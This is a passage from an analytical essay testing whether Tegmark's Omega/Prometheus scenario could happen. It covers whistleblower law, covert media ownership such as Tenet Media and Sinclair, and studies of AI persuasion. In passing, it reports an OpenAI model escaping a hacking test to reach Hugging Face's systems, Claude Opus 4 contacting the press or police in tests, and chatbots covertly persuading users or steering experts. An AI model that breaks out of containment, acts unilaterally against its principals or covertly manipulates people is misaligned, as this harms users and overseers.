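Congress may extend the protection for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections, for contractors as well as employees, as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. That bill was still unfinished in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*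 (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the House with one from a Senate committee. The amendment would make it safer for an AI company's employees to speak, but most people at a front company still wouldn't know that they had anything to report about AI.

### Could the AI give itself away?

The essay's plan depends on AI workers that do whatever their owner wants and, according to a footnote, on the owner being able to check that they are really doing it.

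An AI could expose its owner by mistake. In 2026, an OpenAI model used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a test of its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that followed in July and would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. If a hidden project's AI did something similar, the victim's security staff would look for the source and might find an unknown company with a secret AI.

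The AI could also refuse to help. Developers train many models to be honest and to turn down harmful requests, and such a model might not agree to write a false cover story. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to email the press or the police in tests where it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and had instructions to act boldly. A project could train its AI to obey instead, but the project may also find it harder to trust an AI that will deceive anyone on request.

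Grimes's formula is little use for estimating the risk that AI workers will reveal the secret, because it assumes that each insider leaks independently. Human insiders have different consciences, but copies of one AI are likely to react to the same situation in much the same way. If none of them talks, the project could gain a thousand workers at almost no risk, but a question that makes one copy reveal the secret will probably work on the others.

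If a front company lets its hidden AI deal with customers, any of them might get secrets out of it by questioning it. The *Wall Street Journal* reporters who persuaded Claude to give away its stock might have got secrets out of it too if it had been given any. The Omegas avoid this risk by keeping Prometheus away from the public, so they have to hire people to deal with the public instead.

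## Could secretly owned media change public opinion and elections?

The Omegas keep Prometheus away from the public, so people encounter its ideas only through the films, courses and news channels that the Omegas secretly own. The channels spend about two years winning viewers' trust before they start trying to persuade them. Parties that adopt the Omegas' slogans eventually win by landslides. This would work only if a hidden owner could buy or build large outlets, audiences trusted those outlets, and slanted coverage changed how people vote.

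### A video company with a secret backer

In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly funding and directing an online video company in Tennessee. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* did not name the company, but CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* reported that Tenet Media's incorporation date in Tennessee records matched the one in the indictment. Both Russians were at large, so no court had tested the charges.

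The prosecutors said that RT sent the company about $9.7 million between October 2023 and August 2024, nearly 90 percent of all the money the company received. The transfers came from shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, and were often labeled as payments for electronics. One payment of $318,800 was supposedly for iPhones. One of the RT employees posed as an outside editor. The other used two invented names to post videos and give the staff instructions. After a terrorist attack in Moscow, she asked one of the founders to blame it on Ukraine and the United States.

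Tenet's commentators already had large audiences, including one with more than 2.4 million YouTube subscribers. Fortune (2024) reported that prosecutors did not accuse the commentators of wrongdoing, and that some had received false information about where the money came from. Their supposed backer, a European financier called Eduard Grigoriann, was a made-up identity, like Ernest Thornhill in *Person of Interest*.

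The charges came only ten months after Tenet's public launch. The Justice Department did not say what first alerted investigators, but it described a trail of bank transfers and messages. Some payments to Tenet, a video company, were labeled as iPhone purchases, which would give a bank good reason to be suspicious.

Tenet shows that a hidden owner can pay for an outlet and influence what it publishes, but not that he can build a large one. Its nearly 2,000 videos got about 16 million views on YouTube. Not counting views on other platforms, each view cost 60 cents, more than the 49 cents the Omegas charge for an episode. The Omegas could have paid for all of it with ten days' income from MTurk. They also start with a film site that has a huge audience, which RT did not have in America.

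### What does an outlet have to disclose?

*Two Russian Media Operatives Indicted for Conspiracy to Violate FARA* (2024) explains that the prosecutors relied on the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) and money-laundering law. FARA requires people to register with the Justice Department if they try to influence the American public on behalf of a foreign government, company or person. It would not have applied if a rich American had secretly paid for the same videos.

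No general American law requires a news outlet to tell its audience who owns it. Broadcasters must report their owners to the Federal Communications Commission, and newspapers and magazines that use the cheaper postage rate for periodicals must print their owners' names once a year. Neither rule covers streaming channels, podcasts or websites, so the Omegas could avoid both by publishing only online.

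The European Media Freedom Act covers all of these outlets. Each must name its owners and make its legal name, contact details and yearly income from state advertising easy for its audience to find, according to *Ownership transparency obligations under Article 6 of the European Media Freedom Act*, from the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom.

According to the legal journal MediaLaws, these duties are largely new for print media, while some countries already required broadcasters to name their beneficial owners. Under a proposed law described in Coimisiún na Meán's *Media service provider reporting obligations*, Ireland would go further by requiring outlets to tell the Irish media regulator whenever they update the information, so that the regulator can keep a national database.

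Enforcement may be difficult. CMPF warns that owners could cite the 2022 court ruling that ended unrestricted public access to the EU's company-ownership registers. When the act began to apply in August 2025, two members of the European Parliament said its value would depend on what governments did with it (European Parliament's *Media Freedom Act enters into application to support democracy and journalism* (2025)).

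### Would the audience trust it?

Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of local television stations in the United States, is the closest real match to the Omegas' news channels. Sinclair isn't secret, but most of its viewers probably don't know that it owns their station, as Miho (2023) points out in *Small screen, big echo?*. A local station shows its channel number and the logo of a national network such as ABC or NBC, and the network chooses most of the programmes. Americans of all political views also trust local television news more than most other sources.

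Sinclair had owned many of its stations for years when it gave their news a conservative slant shortly before the 2004 election. It produced national segments and told the stations to include them in their local news. Viewers saw the same presenters and logo as before, so the new material benefited from the trust the stations had earned by reporting on traffic and the weather.

Viewers also seem to have stayed when Sinclair bought more stations. In September 2017 it took over 14 stations, ten of which had their own news programmes. The share of time those programmes gave to national politics rose by about a quarter, and their language moved to the right compared with other stations in the same markets. Over the next few months the programmes lost only about 600 households from a typical audience of 25,000, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But stations that Sinclair had owned for longer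 had much smaller audiences than their local competitors, so viewers may leave slowly. The Omegas could accept losing some viewers, because their channels already lose money on purpose.

Tenet won trust more quickly by hiring commentators whose audiences already trusted them. YouTube removed Tenet's channel within days of the indictment, but the commentators still had their own channels and followers. A hidden owner can gain an audience at once by hiring famous presenters, but may lose it just as quickly if they leave.

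### How many votes can a channel move?

It is hard to measure how a news channel affects votes, because people choose channels they already agree with. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) avoided this problem by studying how Fox News spread. The channel started in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times for reasons that had little to do with local politics. By November 2000 it was available in about a fifth of American towns with cable.

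DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that, between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained Fox News than in similar towns without it. Voting trends in the two groups had not differed before Fox News existed, which makes it more likely that the channel caused the difference. They estimated that it gave the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in the 2000 election, which George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

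Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40 percent of the places the earlier study had counted as having no Fox News did have it. Such a mistake normally makes an effect look smaller than it is, and they confirmed the effect on voting with a different method, which used channel numbers. People watch a channel more if its number is low, and cable companies had mostly numbered new channels in the order they arrived. Where a lower number led people to watch Fox News for an extra two and a half minutes a week, the Republican vote among those viewers rose by 0.3 points.

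They then modeled viewers and voters to estimate how elections would have gone without Fox News. The Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect grew as the channel gained viewers and moved further right. The later estimates depend more on the model's assumptions than the 2000 estimate does. But Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024), in *From viewers to voters*, also used channel numbers and found that Fox News had helped Republican candidates for president, Congress and state governor over the past decade.

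Slanted coverage doesn't always persuade viewers. Martin and Yurukoglu found no clear effect from watching a little more MSNBC, which moved to the left during the period they studied.

Miho compared counties whose Sinclair stations changed their content in 2004 with counties that never received Sinclair's slanted news. By 2012 the change had raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 2.5 points, and in 2016 and 2020 the effect was about twice as large. It was strongest in places with shrinking populations and few college graduates. These places were moving towards the Republicans in those years anyway, so other causes may explain part of the effect, although Miho ran several checks for this.

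Sinclair's viewers changed their votes more than their opinions on policy. Miho found that people without a college education became more hostile to immigration, but found no robust increase in support for traditional Republican policies such as smaller government. This is a problem for the Omegas, whose slogans include open borders and cuts in government services. If their channels worked like Sinclair's, they might get their candidates elected without persuading viewers to support these policies.

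Coverage by Fox News and Sinclair changed votes even though the public could easily find out who owned the outlets. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the Fox News effect was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000, which suggests that viewers had not learned to recognise the slant and discount it. A law that makes outlets name their owners might therefore help journalists and regulators more than it protects viewers.

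### Is AI better at persuading people?

Prometheus could write better propaganda than any television producer if its skill at writing software carries over. The best evidence on existing AI is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford researchers first published in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The researchers recruited 6,923 people online for 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

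The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

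In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and AI by about 21p. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But a conversation that changes someone's opinion doesn't necessarily get them to act, so these results can't show how many votes an AI would win.

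The AI won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation and 12 in a slow one. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were bad at noticing false ones.

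This advantage would be hard to use on television, because a presenter can't talk five times as fast as everyone else. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, describes another large experiment in which conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single fixed message, and tailoring the arguments to each person added little. The Omegas' online courses, which show each student a tailored series of videos, would be more persuasive if students could argue with them.

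#### Why hidden persuasion may be weaker

People in these experiments agreed to discuss politics for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to secret influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave them a chatbot to use for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, but the third group also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

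Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The hidden persuader, a chatbot, had to wait for users to raise its subject. Someone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet may not mention economic policy for weeks, and a chatbot that kept raising it would reveal its aim. It also couldn't fit 37 claims into a reply about something else. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

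But this experiment tested a hidden argument, and the Omegas' news channels hide only who owns them. They can discuss politics every evening, as Tenet's commentators did, because viewers expect it from a news channel. The experiment's result is a stronger objection to the Omegas' dramas and online courses, which people don't watch for politics.

Hidden influence can also be strong when people ask for advice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts analyse data with an AI agent that secretly favoured one of two reasonable options at each step. The experts chose the favoured option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. These were technical choices with two defensible answers, and people hold political views more firmly. The finding applies better to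 the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a chief executive's AI advises powerful people, than to a television network.

Pretending to be human might make an AI less persuasive. In experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. People may behave differently when they discuss an election.

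### Two years of trust, then persuasion

The measured effects look like this:

| What people saw or did | Effect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News became available (DellaVigna and Kaplan) | 0.4 to 0.7 points of the vote | Within 4 years |
| Local news gained a slant (Miho) | 2.5 points of the vote, later about 5 | After 8 years, then 12 to 16 |
| A conversation with an AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points on an opinion scale, later 1.9 | At once, then after 5 to 10 months |
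| A chatbot argued covertly (Velez and colleagues) | 1 point on a policy question | Over 8 weeks |

The effects in these rows are only roughly comparable, because a point of vote share is not the same as a point on an opinion scale. The first two effects come from years of repeated exposure in real elections, while the third comes from 15 minutes of close attention.

Sinclair's history supports the Omegas' approach of earning an audience's trust before slanting the news. Its stations already had their viewers' trust when the slant began, and most viewers apparently kept watching. But Sinclair's influence on elections took years to appear, much longer than the Omegas take to change voters' minds. Miho found little change in the gap between the two groups of counties until 2008, four years after the new segments started.

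Secretly owned media would have to persuade far more voters to produce a landslide than to tip a close election. Suppose voters are evenly divided, and the channels reach 30 percent of them. Half of that audience, or 15 percent of all voters, supports the other side. If the channels persuade one in twenty of these opponents, the Omegas' candidate gains 0.75 points and wins by 50.75 to 49.25. For the candidate to win by 60 to 40, the channels would have to persuade two-thirds of them. If the channels reached every voter, they would have to persuade one in five of the other side's supporters.

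The Omegas therefore need a much larger audience than Sinclair's, or much better persuasion. In the story they have both. Most voters have also become richer, and the Omegas' companies have given many of them jobs. Voters whose incomes have doubled may like the slogans without needing a television drama to persuade them, so the story's landslides are more plausible as a reward for prosperity than as a result of slanted news.

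### Do small effects matter?

A hidden owner would need to shift only a small share of votes to change the result of a close election. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, or about 78,000 votes in total. Miho estimated that the Democrats would have won all three states without Sinclair's slant. The calculation was rough and assumed the same effect everywhere, but even an effect a quarter as large could decide elections that close.

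Money wouldn't be much of an obstacle. Simon cites an estimate that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. At that price, a million votes would cost at most $75 million, less than one day of the Omegas' film revenue. But the price would rise as the campaign ran out of people willing to listen. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

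Martin and Yurukoglu found that cable news channels could influence elections substantially more if they had a single owner. The Fox News effect was smaller in towns with more channels, perhaps because viewers there heard other views. Secret ownership could remove this protection without anyone noticing. A sceptical viewer might check a left-wing channel's story on a right-wing channel, unaware that the Omegas own both.

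#### Who would push back?

In Tegmark's story nobody else has an AI like Prometheus, and the Omegas' opponents can't agree on a response. In 2026 opposing parties and newspapers could use public AI to answer the Omegas' arguments, and voters could ask a chatbot whether a story was true. If, for example, the Omegas' AI moves an undecided voter 15 points one way and a public model moves her 13 points back, the Omegas gain only 2 points from having the better AI. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models, of the kind any party can buy access to, on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

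Corrections seem to work. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI could strengthen their belief as well as weaken it, but a later correction reversed the harm. Telling the AI to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A hidden project would not have to give its AI that instruction, although the Omegas could do a great deal with carefully chosen true stories.

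A correction helps only people who see it, and rivals can't issue one unless they know what to correct. They can answer a false claim about a candidate fairly easily, but would find it much harder to answer a slight change in which stories come first after two years of good local reporting. The effect of a single conversation on someone's views fades, but a nightly news programme can keep renewing its influence.

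The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why nobody has seen AI change politics if it is already better than the best human persuaders. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, yet he finds no evidence that it works outside experiments. That lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that a somewhat better AI would produce landslides, but a weaker reason to doubt small effects, which are hard to detect. DellaVigna and Kaplan did not publish their estimate of Fox News's effect on the 2000 election until 2007, and they could make it only because the channel had reached some towns before others.

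Researchers might notice similarities in the Omegas' news coverage before they noticed its effect on votes. Martin and Yurukoglu measured slant by comparing the words used on news channels with those used by Republicans and Democrats in Congress. The same method could show that dozens of channels with different registered owners had begun using the same phrases in the same month. Some of the channels might just be copying a popular competitor, but a reporter would have a list of companies to investigate.
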